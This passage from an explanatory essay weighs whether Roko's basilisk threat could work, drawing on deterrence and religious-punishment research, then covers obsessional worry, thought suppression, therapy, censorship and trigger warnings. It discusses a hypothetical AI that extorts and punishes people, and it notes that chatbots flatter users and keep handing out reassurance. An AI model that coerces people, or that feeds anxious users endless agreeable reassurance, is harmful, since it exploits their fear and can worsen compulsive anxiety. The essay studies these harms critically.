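Research on crime suggests that people pay attention to the probability of punishment. In the 18th century, Cesare Beccaria wrote that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression if it is certain. The criminologist Daniel Nagin refined this in *Deterrence* (2017), concluding that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on Nagin's earlier work, makes the same point and adds that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent when criminals see little chance of getting caught.

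Nagin discusses five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

| The threat | What happened |
|---|---|
| Jail, soon and almost certain, for not paying a court fine | Many more people paid |
| 25 years or more for a third serious offence in California | People with two such convictions had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people with one |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
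| Adult courts instead of juvenile courts at age 18 in Florida | No detectable fall in offending |
| Adult courts instead of juvenile courts, in a national survey of young men | They thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points more likely, but didn't clearly offend less |

He infers that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional crimes, and possibly none. This agrees with the finding that very frightening messages are no more effective than moderately frightening ones. It suggests that the AI would gain little by threatening people with eternal punishment rather than ten years of it.

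The study of unpaid fines is the closest to Roko's threat, since both involve threatening people to make them hand over money. The researchers called their result "the miracle of the cells", and the threat of jail worked without a long sentence. The debtors knew how much they had to pay and expected to go to jail soon if they didn't. Roko's AI can threaten a far longer punishment, but people don't know how much they would have to give, and few expect it to punish them.

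These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment on electric shocks, where people treated a 1% chance of a shock as almost as bad as a 99% chance. This may be because the decisions were different. Someone naming a price in a questionnaire has just been told to think about a shock, whereas a burglar may be thinking mostly about what he will steal. If so, the basilisk would influence people most while they are reading about it, and much less when they have to renew a monthly donation.

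Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. For the AI, these would include the chance that anybody builds it and the chance that it follows through. A superintelligence might be better than any police force at identifying people who knew about it and refused to help, but that would raise only one of the probabilities. If it could identify 99% of the people who refused, but each of the other two chances was 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of punishment would be just under one in a million.

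Nagin also suggests that getting caught matters so much because an arrest can damage a person's reputation and lose them their family's respect, whatever sentence they receive. Social pressure works against the basilisk's threat, because people don't lose friends for failing to help a hypothetical AI, but they might look foolish if they gave away their savings out of fear of one.

Less is known about how delay affects deterrence. Nagin says researchers have neglected the question, partly because delay is hard to measure. He adds that its effect is unclear even in theory, since a person facing prison might prefer to get it over with. The deterrence research therefore can't show how much it matters that Roko's punishment is decades away. Most of that research also concerns people at high risk of offending, who may think about the future very differently from LessWrong readers who calculate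 expected losses.

### Punishment by gods

The threat of hell resembles the basilisk more closely than the threat of prison does. The punishment is severe and comes long after the offence, and no living person can check whether it exists. If fear of hell changes behaviour, a threat can work without anyone seeing it carried out.

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, compared survey answers from 143,197 people in 67 countries with official statistics on ten kinds of crime. Among countries with the same level of belief in heaven, those where belief in hell was one standard deviation more common had crime rates almost two standard deviations lower. Belief in heaven was associated with higher crime rates, about as strongly. The results for overall crime held when they controlled for national wealth, inequality, imprisonment,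 religious attendance and several other factors.

If belief in heaven and belief in hell both rise by one standard deviation, the predicted crime rate hardly changes, because the two relationships nearly cancel out. Crime is higher where more people believe in heaven than in hell, and the size of this gap accounts for 54% of the variation between countries. Because the two beliefs usually go together, it is difficult to estimate the effect of belief in hell alone.

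The crime figures come from police, courts and other government bodies, and countries differ in how many crimes people report and officials record. Homicide is usually the crime least likely to go uncounted. With all the other factors included, its link with belief in hell did not meet the strict standard that Shariff and Rhemtulla recommend for a study with so many comparisons. The links for four of the ten crimes did meet it, and the link for kidnapping tended in the opposite direction.

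Shariff and Rhemtulla acknowledge that a correlation between countries doesn't prove that fear of hell prevents crime. Crime might affect what people believe, or a society that values punishment might have both stricter courts and a stricter religion. They think a causal effect is plausible because laboratory studies point in the same direction. In one, Christians wrote for ten minutes about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing human, or something neutral, and then had a chance to overpay themselves for solving anagrams. Those who had written about a forgiving God overpaid themselves by nearly $2, while the other groups did so by less than 50 cents.

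This experiment is better evidence that thinking about forgiveness weakens people's restraint than that thinking about punishment strengthens it. People who wrote about a punishing God took no less than those who wrote about something neutral, but the neutral group took so little that taking less was hardly possible.

Purzycki and colleagues (2016), in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, studied individuals instead of countries. They asked 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, to divide coins between a distant stranger of the same religion and either themselves or someone local. Each person was supposed to roll a die to decide where each coin went, but nobody else could tell whether they followed the result. People who believed their god knew what humans were doing and punished wrongdoing gave more to the strangers. This is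 also a correlation. Fair-minded people may imagine stricter gods, or the same upbringing may teach both honesty and fear of God.

Belief in divine punishment could change behaviour without contradicting the research on deterrence, because a devout person may regard God's judgement as certain, however distant it is. In the mostly Muslim countries of Asia that Shariff and Rhemtulla included, 91% of people believed in hell. Only about 5% of respondents in the 2016 survey thought the basilisk argument was correct.

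Religions also do much more than make threats. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* describes religion as a collection of beliefs, teachings and rituals that arose for different reasons. A child who grows up in a religion may hear about hell from parents and teachers years before they can question it, and then keep hearing about it every week among other believers. Most people who know the basilisk argument came across it online as teenagers or adults, often as a curiosity or a joke. They have no ceremony to remind them of the threat, and according to LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk*, the community where the argument began broadly rejected it.

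Religious commands are also easier to follow. A believer who wants to avoid hell knows that stealing is wrong, and stealing is also illegal and the neighbours disapprove of it. Roko's AI would punish people for failing to make an unusual sacrifice that hardly anybody else thinks they owe. Even a sincere believer in the AI would have trouble knowing when they had done enough.

It's hard to say which of these differences matters most. Shariff and Rhemtulla found that the link between belief in hell and overall crime remained after they controlled for attendance at services, which suggests that regular worship isn't the whole explanation. But attendance is a crude measure of religious life, and we can't learn much from a national average about how any one person came to fear hell. The comparison with religion shows that a community could in principle make the basilisk more persuasive by teaching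 it early, repeating it often and agreeing on what the AI demands, though no such community is known to exist.

### How researchers could test the threat

No published experiment appears to have presented people with the basilisk argument and measured what they did afterwards. It would be hard to justify frightening volunteers with the threat of endless torture to see whether they donate, but researchers could test a similar threat in a game played for small amounts of money.

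Suppose each volunteer receives $10 and can give $2 of it to a common fund. Each gift makes it more likely that another person, the late player, will join the game and receive $20. The late player can then pay 10 cents to take $5 from anyone who gave nothing. The gifts are final by then, so the late player gains nothing by punishing. The volunteers can't communicate with the late player and have to predict what that person will do. A volunteer who cares only about money should give if they think the chance of losing $5 by giving nothing is above 40%.

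A second group would play the same game with a late player who can't punish anyone. Some people in that group would still give, out of kindness or curiosity, so the response rate is the share of people who give in the first group minus the share who give in the second. With about 500 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% of people giving to 16%.

Changing the rules would show which theory best fits this kind of threat. Nagin's work suggests that more people would give if the rules forced the late player to punish, and that raising the penalty from $5 to $8 would matter less. Witte's model suggests that people would stop giving if a second late player might punish the givers, because giving would no longer make them safe. Researchers could also ask the volunteers whether they expect the late player to follow through. If most expect a bluff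 and keep their money, people can work out the main objection to the basilisk argument for themselves.

Everyone would know the rules before agreeing to take part, and nobody could lose more than the researchers had given them. But losing $5 isn't frightening, so the game would test how people reason about a threat from someone who doesn't yet exist, but not what they do when they dread it. The experiment described earlier, on people who already know the basilisk argument and are uneasy about it, would be a better way to study dread.

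## How a frightening idea becomes persistent worry, and what eases it

In the 2016 survey, most people who had worried about the basilisk stopped within a minute, but a few worried for months. Those who stopped so quickly can't all have worked out why an AI would do better to bluff, and most probably left the question open and got on with something else. Some people who keep worrying know the objections well, so the difference may lie in how people deal with the doubt that remains after an explanation.

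### Questions that lead to more questions

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a LessWrong moderator wrote that about once a month, a new user who was afraid of the basilisk or something like it would post about it. Others would explain why there was nothing to fear, and the new user would then ask about a special case the explanation hadn't covered. In the moderator's experience, no amount of explanation really satisfied these people, who kept wondering whether they had misunderstood something and were still in danger.

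Moderators mostly see the people who post. They would not notice someone who read an explanation, felt better and closed the page, so explanations may work more often than this account suggests. The moderator also reported never seeing anyone go from really worried to not worried, but people who recover have little reason to come back and say so.

A long LessWrong thread from January 2026 shows how such an exchange can continue. A user asked for one reasonably clear reason why acausal extortion doesn't work, one that would hold however deeply a person had already gone into the subject. Someone answered that people can choose not to act on such threats, and the user asked whether they always have that choice. Another person said that no one can model a superintelligence accurately enough to be threatened by it, and the user replied that the model might not need to be very accurate. A third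 listed five unlikely things that would all have to happen and put the chance at about 1 in 10 billion, but the user had a different scenario in mind. Later the user went through six reasons LessWrong users give for dismissing the threat, found them all wrong or doubtful, and asked whether anyone could think of more.

The form of an argument doesn't show whether the person making it is afraid, because a philosopher defending a thesis would also look for the gap in each objection. The moderator therefore suggests that people ask themselves why they are still thinking about the subject. They may be curious, or responding sensibly to an important question. But if they are distressed, the moderator thinks it more likely that the worry has started to sustain itself, or that they were already anxious for some other reason and the anxiety came to focus on the basilisk. The moderator concedes that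 people find it hard to tell this about themselves.

### Doubt and reassurance

People with what psychologists call *intolerance of uncertainty* find it very hard not to know how something will turn out, even when a bad outcome is unlikely. Suppose each good explanation halves a person's remaining doubt about the basilisk. Seven explanations would reduce it to less than 1% of what it was, and most people would have stopped asking long before that. Someone who needs the doubt to be zero will keep asking, because no number of explanations can remove it completely.

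The basilisk is well suited to keeping such a person worried. By the insurance argument, even a tiny remaining doubt is too much. That doubt may also last for decades, whereas a student who is afraid of failing an exam gets the result within weeks.

New versions of the threat are also easy to invent, so explaining why one fails seldom rules out all the others. In another LessWrong thread, a user accepted that people can't predict a superintelligence well enough for it to extort them, but asked about an alien who controls one. An alien's mind might be simpler, so the usual objection might not apply. Others replied that nobody knows what such an alien would want, and the user answered that it could want anything, even a particular flavour of ice cream.

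A person who can't bear the doubt may turn to reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking for proof that the feared thing won't happen. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* (2026) describes a loop in which a distressed person asks for reassurance, the answer brings relief, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again when the distress returns. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement because removing something unpleasant makes the behaviour more frequent.

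People with OCD often feel driven to do things that relieve the anxiety their unwanted thoughts cause, and seeking reassurance is a common example. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) summarises experiments and interviews in which people with OCD sought reassurance persistently and often covertly, and asked for more when an answer didn't feel certain enough. When relatives repeatedly answer the same questions, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well.

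Explaining the bluffing problem to a frightened reader can still help, because the first explanation gives them information they didn't have, and many people need nothing more. A reader who asks for the tenth time learns nothing new, and the answer mainly brings a few hours of relief.

### When thinking seems to be the danger

Some people believe that thinking about an event makes it more likely, or that thinking about doing something wrong is as bad as doing it. Psychologists call this *thought-action fusion*. Someone might picture their sister dying in a car crash and feel that they have put her at risk. A therapist can usually treat this as a mistake, since picturing a crash doesn't make it more likely.

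In the basilisk argument, thinking about the AI supposedly makes someone a target. A person who accepts this may see every stray thought about the AI as a further risk. They may then review their earlier thoughts to check whether any were detailed enough to make them a target, which leads them to think about the AI in still more detail.

One reader who had thought about the subject for about ten months described something similar in a comment on the moderator's guide. The reader mainly worried about having already thought in too much detail. The moderator had included Critch's ideas about norms among superintelligences partly to give worried people something more interesting to think about, but the ideas made this reader a little more afraid. The reader reasoned that if short arguments are enough, as Critch thinks, then the reader's own general way of imagining AIs and aliens might be enough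 too.

The bluffing problem applies to this reader as much as to anyone else. But someone who wants certainty can look for a gap in that explanation too.

The moderator also offers an argument meant to work whether or not the threat is real. If thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, people should stop, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. The logic is sound, but it may not calm someone who already fears that their thoughts are dangerous, because it leaves that possibility open. Such a person could see their next unwanted thought as a failure with terrible consequences. Yudkowsky's 2010 warning in capital letters was even more likely to have this effect.

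The fear also resembles *scrupulosity*, a form of OCD in which people are preoccupied with sin or moral failure. NOCD, a company that sells therapy for OCD, gives the example of a person who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether lying or swearing is a sin. A person who fears Roko's AI can likewise always think of something else they should have given. A believer can ask a priest what their religion requires, and a sensible priest may refuse to answer the same question twice, but nobody has the authority to say what a hypothetical AI would require.

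People can fear the basilisk without having scrupulosity or any other disorder. In the 2016 survey, respondents with OCD were more likely than others to report anxiety about it, but the organiser didn't ask what form their OCD took.

### Whether people can stop thinking about it

The moderator's main advice is to let the worry wind down by thinking about something else or going outside for fresh air. One user who had received similar advice complained that it was like telling a depressed person to be happy. A moderator replied that it was more like a depressed person giving a particular reason why life is bad, and remaining depressed even if a friend disproved it.

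Many people believe that trying not to think about something makes it come back more strongly. The best-known evidence is from 1987, when Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, reported an experiment with 34 students. Each student sat alone for five minutes and said aloud whatever came to mind. Half of them had instructions not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. For the next five minutes they had to try to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. The researchers counted bell rings and mentions of the bear:

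| Group | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the thought first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Thought about the bear first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Nobody stopped thinking about the bear completely for long, and on average it came to mind more than once a minute. The thought usually returned when a student had finished a sentence and fallen silent. Students who had suppressed the thought first later mentioned or signalled it about a third more often than those who had started by thinking about it, an effect researchers call a rebound. In a second experiment, students who had one specific thing to think about instead were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

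This is a small study, and the students showed the rebound when someone had asked them to think about the bear. Worried readers who try to stop thinking about the basilisk aren't usually asked to think about it again five minutes later.

Later studies cast doubt on the rebound. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a 2020 meta-analysis, combined 31 studies and found an average rebound of only 0.19 standard deviations. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and after the researchers corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the rebound from zero. They caution that the correction is less reliable when results vary as much as these do. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, complains that people accept the rebound as a psychological fact although the findings are very inconsistent.

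While people were suppressing a thought, they had it much less often than people who were concentrating on it (a difference of 1.38 standard deviations). This is a weak test of suppression, since the other group was thinking about it on purpose. The result reversed when people had to do something else at the same time, such as remember a string of numbers or put up with pain. They then had the unwanted thought more often than those who were trying to have it, by 0.34 standard deviations. Lying awake and exhausted at three in the morning may have a similar effect.

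Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested suppression on people's own fears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults from 16 countries, who listed things they feared might happen to them, along with hopes and routine, neutral events. Each event had a cue word to remind them of it. Over three days of online training, 61 people practised suppressing some of their fears and 59 practised on neutral events. A cue appeared in red for four seconds, and the person had to recognise the event and then keep any thought or image of it out of mind. They did this 36 times for each event.

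Straight after the training, people remembered fewer details of the events they had practised suppressing than of similar events they hadn't, and found the suppressed events less vivid and less upsetting. The suppressed fears showed no sign of rebounding. Of the 61 people who had suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid than before, but five said the same of fears they had left alone. The group that suppressed fears also reported less worry and depression and greater well-being. Among the 23 most anxious people in that group, worry fell by 44%.

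Some of this improvement probably had other causes, since worry also fell among people who had suppressed only neutral events. The difference between the groups on a combined measure of mental health was barely statistically significant and had disappeared after three months. But the people who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before the training. The more anxious people had been at the start, the more they still benefited, and about four in five said they had kept using the technique.

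Fear of the basilisk wouldn't have qualified for Mamat and Anderson's study, which required every fear to be about a specific event in the person's own life that could happen within two years and would last no more than a day. They also didn't study a group with OCD, and suppression may work less well for such people. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020) combined 25 studies of a similar memory task. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) reports that healthy people in such studies tend to forget what they suppress, but that the effect wasn't clear in people with psychological disorders or high levels of similar symptoms.

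Niczyporuk concludes that suppression can be useful, depending on the person and the situation. People whose unwanted thoughts keep coming back, as in OCD, may be better off not trying it. Failed suppression can be frustrating and upsetting, particularly for people who believe that their thoughts can cause harm. For most people who have just read about the basilisk, deciding to think about something else seems to carry little risk. Someone who has tried that for weeks without success has good reason to try another approach.

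### Treatment for obsessional worry

The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is *exposure and response prevention*, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A person deliberately faces whatever sets off the unwanted thoughts, without doing any of the things that usually relieve the anxiety. Zaboski and colleagues report that meta-analyses have found large effects on symptoms. Clinical guidelines recommend exposure therapy as one of the first treatments to try, and selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a type of antidepressant, can also help.

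According to the theory Zaboski and colleagues favour, exposure gradually teaches a person a sense of safety that competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. The person learns this by expecting something bad to happen and finding that it doesn't. Reassurance can interfere because it ends the uncertainty too soon. Someone who asks a friend "Are my hands clean?" doesn't find out what would have happened if they hadn't asked.

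With a therapist's help, a person afraid of the basilisk might read a sentence saying that a future AI could punish them, and then refrain from looking up a rebuttal, asking anyone about it or going over the argument in their head. They may have expected the doubt to be unbearable or to keep them awake all night, and they can find out whether it is, even though they can't find out right away whether the AI will punish them.

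This is almost the opposite of suppression, because the person lets the frightening thought stay and stops trying to answer it. The moderator's advice makes more sense if people take it this way. Someone who goes for a walk with the basilisk still on their mind, and doesn't try to solve it, is doing something similar to response prevention. If they spend the walk checking whether the thought has gone, they are still treating it as a threat.

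In CBT, people may also examine how reasonable a thought is, practise accepting that it is there, or put off worrying until a fixed time and place. With the basilisk, examining the thought could easily turn into another debate about decision theory, although a commenter on the moderator's guide pointed out that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help someone with their anxiety about it.

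Several of the moderator's other suggestions agree with this research. One is that people who can't stop thinking about the basilisk consider seeing a therapist, or a psychiatrist who can check for depression or an anxiety disorder. The moderator guesses that such a condition plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. The moderator's suggestions of sleep, exercise and time with friends are also sensible, and Niczyporuk cites evidence that people are worse at suppressing thoughts when they are short of sleep. But this is general health advice and doesn't replace treatment for OCD.

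The moderator also provides a script for asking a friend to talk the problem through seriously for a couple of hours, in one or two conversations. The limit is a good idea because it stops the friend from becoming a permanent source of reassurance. The stated aim is riskier, because the person asks for help understanding the basilisk well enough to move on, and someone who never feels they understand it well enough will want a third conversation. The friend could agree beforehand not to answer any more questions about it after the second. A person can also use the guide for reassurance by rereading it every night.

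Treatment doesn't work for everyone. Exposure is very distressing, and Niczyporuk notes that many patients quit and others still have some symptoms after finishing. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that 1% to 3% of people have OCD at some point in their lives, and many of them don't get timely or adequate care. Nobody appears to have tested any treatment specifically on fear of the basilisk. But obsessional fears often concern things nobody can disprove, and treatment doesn't depend on disproving them.

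### Chatbots that keep answering

In the January 2026 thread, people eventually stopped replying. One said the conversation was going in circles, and another thanked the user and left. Friends and relatives get tired in the same way. Zaboski and colleagues think this "therapeutic friction" is useful because it leaves a person with the doubt long enough to learn that they can live with it.

A chatbot replies in seconds, at any hour, to the exact fear a person describes, and it will answer the same question fifty times. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, partly because companies train them on ratings from people who like agreeable answers. Someone afraid of the basilisk could ask one for a rebuttal, then for a version of the threat that avoids the rebuttal, and then for a rebuttal to that. If they ask whether it can completely rule out the threat, an honest answer is no, and they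 may start asking again.

Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She used ChatGPT several times a day when she was uncertain about something, but could go days without it otherwise. She asked it whether graduate schools would accept her and whether she and her former boyfriend would get back together. The predictions about graduate school made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop asking for them. Knowing that chatbots flatter people, she told it not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" She trusted it more when it warned her that an answer would be hard to read.

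This is one patient's account of her own behaviour, and she had sought reassurance from other people long before she used a chatbot. Her anxiety may have led her to use it more, whether or not the chatbot made her anxiety worse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) summarises one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

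Zaboski and colleagues present their account as hypotheses, and say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with what people learn in exposure therapy. On health anxiety, *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (2026) finds no direct evidence so far that chatbots cause the spiral in which people look up their symptoms and become more afraid. Computing researchers have paid little attention to OCD. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) reports that a July 2025 search of a major digital library of computing research found only nine publications with the condition in their titles.

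Companies could reduce the problem by changing how their chatbots respond. When a user keeps asking the same question, a chatbot could point this out and decline to go through the argument again. Zaboski and colleagues observe that products differ and change without notice, so two people using the same chatbot in the same month may get quite different responses.

### Fear of AI catastrophe

It is harder to say when someone is worrying too much about AI in general. In a comment on the 2023 guide, the moderator called AI at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century. The moderator thought people should take in that danger, perhaps grieve, and then do whatever seems right. But many newcomers probably find the arguments for AI catastrophe about as bewildering as those for acausal extortion, and the moderator wasn't sure how they could tell when they had thought about either for long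 enough.

Another commenter suggested that people can stop researching when reasonable effort turns up nothing more, even if they don't yet know enough. Most people reach that point with the basilisk within a day or so, because there is no new evidence to wait for. New evidence about AI in general appears every month, and some of it might affect a person's choice of career or how they vote, so reading about it can be worthwhile. But somebody who checks the same forecasts ten times in an evening is probably looking for relief. A therapist couldn't honestly promise such a person that AI is safe, but could still help them check less often.

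Taking these ideas seriously doesn't have to make people miserable. The moderator knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion. Some worked on AI safety, and others had ordinary jobs, went hiking and made music.

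## Whether silence and warnings reduce harm

Someone who wants to spare others this kind of worry could keep quiet about the basilisk or warn people before describing it. Nobody appears to have measured how well either works for the basilisk, but researchers have measured both for other subjects, from political news to graphic photographs. They have also studied how the way people are told something affects them.

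### Censorship that people notice

The usual objection to suppression is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. It is named after Barbra Streisand, who drew attention to pictures of her Malibu home by trying to get them taken off the internet. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) mentions a similar case in France. The country's intelligence agency allegedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed, news of the request started an international campaign, and the article became the most viewed page on the site.

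Hobbs and Roberts's own research is about a much larger case, and they counted the people who gave up as well as those who didn't. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. They collected posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block attracted no new users and nearly half of the old ones stopped, so there was no Streisand effect.

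Surprisingly, 53% carried on, even though few people in China had ever used the software needed to get around such blocks. One of these apps rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China within a day. The software also opened sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts rose by more than 600% that day. Nearly 80% of the accounts these users first followed were in entertainment or sport, but by their second day the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as longer-standing users. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also jumped, with one of the largest gains going to the list of websites China blocks. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people evade the censor to keep up a habit and then come across other forbidden things.

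They expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading it. LessWrong's ban was sudden, and reading about the basilisk elsewhere carried no penalty. But nobody had a habit of reading Roko's post, and the site had plenty of other things to read. Curiosity about the ban probably spread the story more than any wish to get the post back, so the ban is closer to the Streisand effect than to the Instagram case.

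The Instagram figures still give a sense of how effective silence would have to be. In the earlier example, a good rebuttal halved each hearer's risk of becoming badly worried, so silence did better only if it kept the argument from more than half of its audience. When the Chinese government blocked Instagram across the whole country, the site lost 47% of the people who had been posting there, just under half. A forum moderator has far less power than a government, but also an easier job, because hardly anyone will install new software to read one blog post.

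### Censorship that nobody notices

Most suppression attracts no attention. Hobbs and Roberts say that most earlier studies found censorship reducing people's access to information, and that even a small inconvenience can put people off, particularly if they don't realise anyone is censoring them. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, and Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted on it on a given day in 2014, compared with 0.026% in mainland China. China also slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have led people to gradually stop using it without looking for a way around the restrictions.

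The famous failures of suppression are a biased sample. Suppose moderators on various sites remove 1,000 posts, and five of the removals cause a scandal. Outsiders hear only about those five and conclude that suppression backfires, although it worked 99.5% of the time.

Suppression can work nearly every time and still increase the total audience. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 attempts to suppress a post succeed, each preventing 200 people from reading it, and the other five cause scandals that each bring in 100,000 readers. The failures add 500,000 readers, while the successes prevent only 199,000. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because successful removals leave little trace.

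A moderator can at least judge whether people are likely to notice a removal. Deleting a new user's post after three people have read it carries far less risk of drawing attention to it than deleting Roko's post did.

### Warnings and curiosity

A writer describing the basilisk may first warn that the idea is dangerous to know and that nervous readers should stop there. The nearest thing psychologists have studied is the trigger warning, a notice that upcoming material may stir up memories or feelings from a bad experience. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies of these warnings. The numbers of studies below come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, and the average effects come from Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention website that summarized an earlier draft of the meta-analysis.

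| What the researchers measured | Studies | Average effect of a warning (standard deviations) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding written material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The only clear effect of the warnings was to make people more anxious while they waited. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which means about two-thirds of the people who got a warning would be more anxious than the average person who didn't. They were just as upset afterwards as people who weren't warned, so the anxiety didn't help them prepare. One likely reason is that the warnings told people they might feel distressed but not what to do about it. Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes, but she tells students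 that a warning won't change how they react and encourages them to take steps to manage their feelings.

Warnings also failed to keep most people away. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a diary study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 recorded the trigger warnings they came across over a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw one looked at the material anyway, citing curiosity. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022) reports that 80% to 85% of participants removed, or wanted to remove, the screens that Instagram puts over sensitive pictures. In both studies, more vulnerable people were no more likely than others to avoid the material.

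These percentages don't prove that warnings attract anyone, because the same people might have looked without one. The studies in the table are better evidence because they compared people who got a warning with people who didn't. On average, the two groups looked about equally often. Bridgland and colleagues describe the results on avoidance as mixed, with some signs that warnings attract people in certain circumstances.

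People expect warnings to work better than they do. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to. Someone who puts a warning on a post about the basilisk may well expect the same, and may then describe the threat more vividly because they assume the people it could upset have already left.

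Hsee and Ruan's experiments, published in 2016 as *The Pandora Effect*, help explain why people look. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes how 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, supposedly left over from another experiment. Some of the pens gave an electric shock when clicked. For one group, the five pens that gave shocks had red stickers and the five that didn't had green ones. These students clicked about three pens, two of them red. The other group's pens all had yellow stickers, so the students couldn't tell which would shock them, and they clicked about five.

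In another experiment, students could press 48 buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They pressed about 39 when most of the labels were question marks and about 28 when most labels identified the sound. Uncertainty tempted them to press, even though finding out brought them no benefit. Those who pressed more buttons felt worse afterwards.

People are curious about only some unpleasant things. In *Choosing the negative*, people chose pictures of other people involved in death, violence or harm more often than neutral pictures, but chose unpleasant scenes from nature less often. A story about a machine that punishes people may attract curiosity as the pictures of death, violence or harm did, though nobody has tested that.

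A post that opens with "this idea may be dangerous, and I won't say why yet" works like the yellow stickers. Readers learn that something unpleasant is coming and can find out what it is only by reading on. They may already be anxious when they reach the argument. The pens hurt for a moment, but a few readers of the basilisk argument keep worrying for months.

The comparison with trigger warnings has limits. Bridgland and colleagues left out general notices such as film age ratings, and most of their participants had been through something traumatic, so the warnings were about reminders of a past experience. A warning about the basilisk instead concerns an idea that is new to the reader. Like the label "information hazard", it may also suggest that the threat is real, which a warning about an upsetting photograph doesn't do.

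The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* adds that most of the 12 studies lasted a single session and measured reactions immediately, mainly among adults in Western countries. Many young people told the article's writers that they like warnings. The writers, who work on guidelines for how young people discuss suicide online, argue that how people share distressing information matters more than whether it carries a warning. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the research on news coverage gives it some support.

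### News reports of suicide

News coverage of suicide is probably the best-studied case of information that can psychologically harm some of the people who receive it. Researchers call this effect the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe whose hero kills himself. Readers were said to have imitated him.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies and based its main results on the 20 with less risk of bias. In the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (likely range 8% to 18%). When reports said how the celebrity had died, deaths by the same means rose by 30%. Coverage of suicide in general had no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which could easily be chance, and most of those studies followed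 people for a few days at most.

The studies compare the number of deaths before and after the coverage, so they can't show that the people who died had read it. Studies that found an effect may also have been more likely to get published. But a rise of 13% across 14 studies is hard to dismiss, and deaths by the reported method rose more, as you would expect if some people were copying what they had read.

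Stories about people who got through a crisis seem to help. Researchers named this benefit the Papageno effect. In Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Papageno is about to kill himself when others talk him out of it. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined randomised trials of such stories. In the six trials that measured suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people (633 participants), those who saw a story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those who didn't, by 0.22 standard deviations. The trials followed people for four weeks at most and found no clear change in their willingness to seek help.

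The people in the comparison groups had seen something unrelated to suicide. In these trials, a careful story about a frightening subject did somewhat better than leaving the subject out, even for the people most at risk. This is the strongest evidence against the view that silence is always safest, but it covers only stories the researchers had chosen because they were clearly hopeful.

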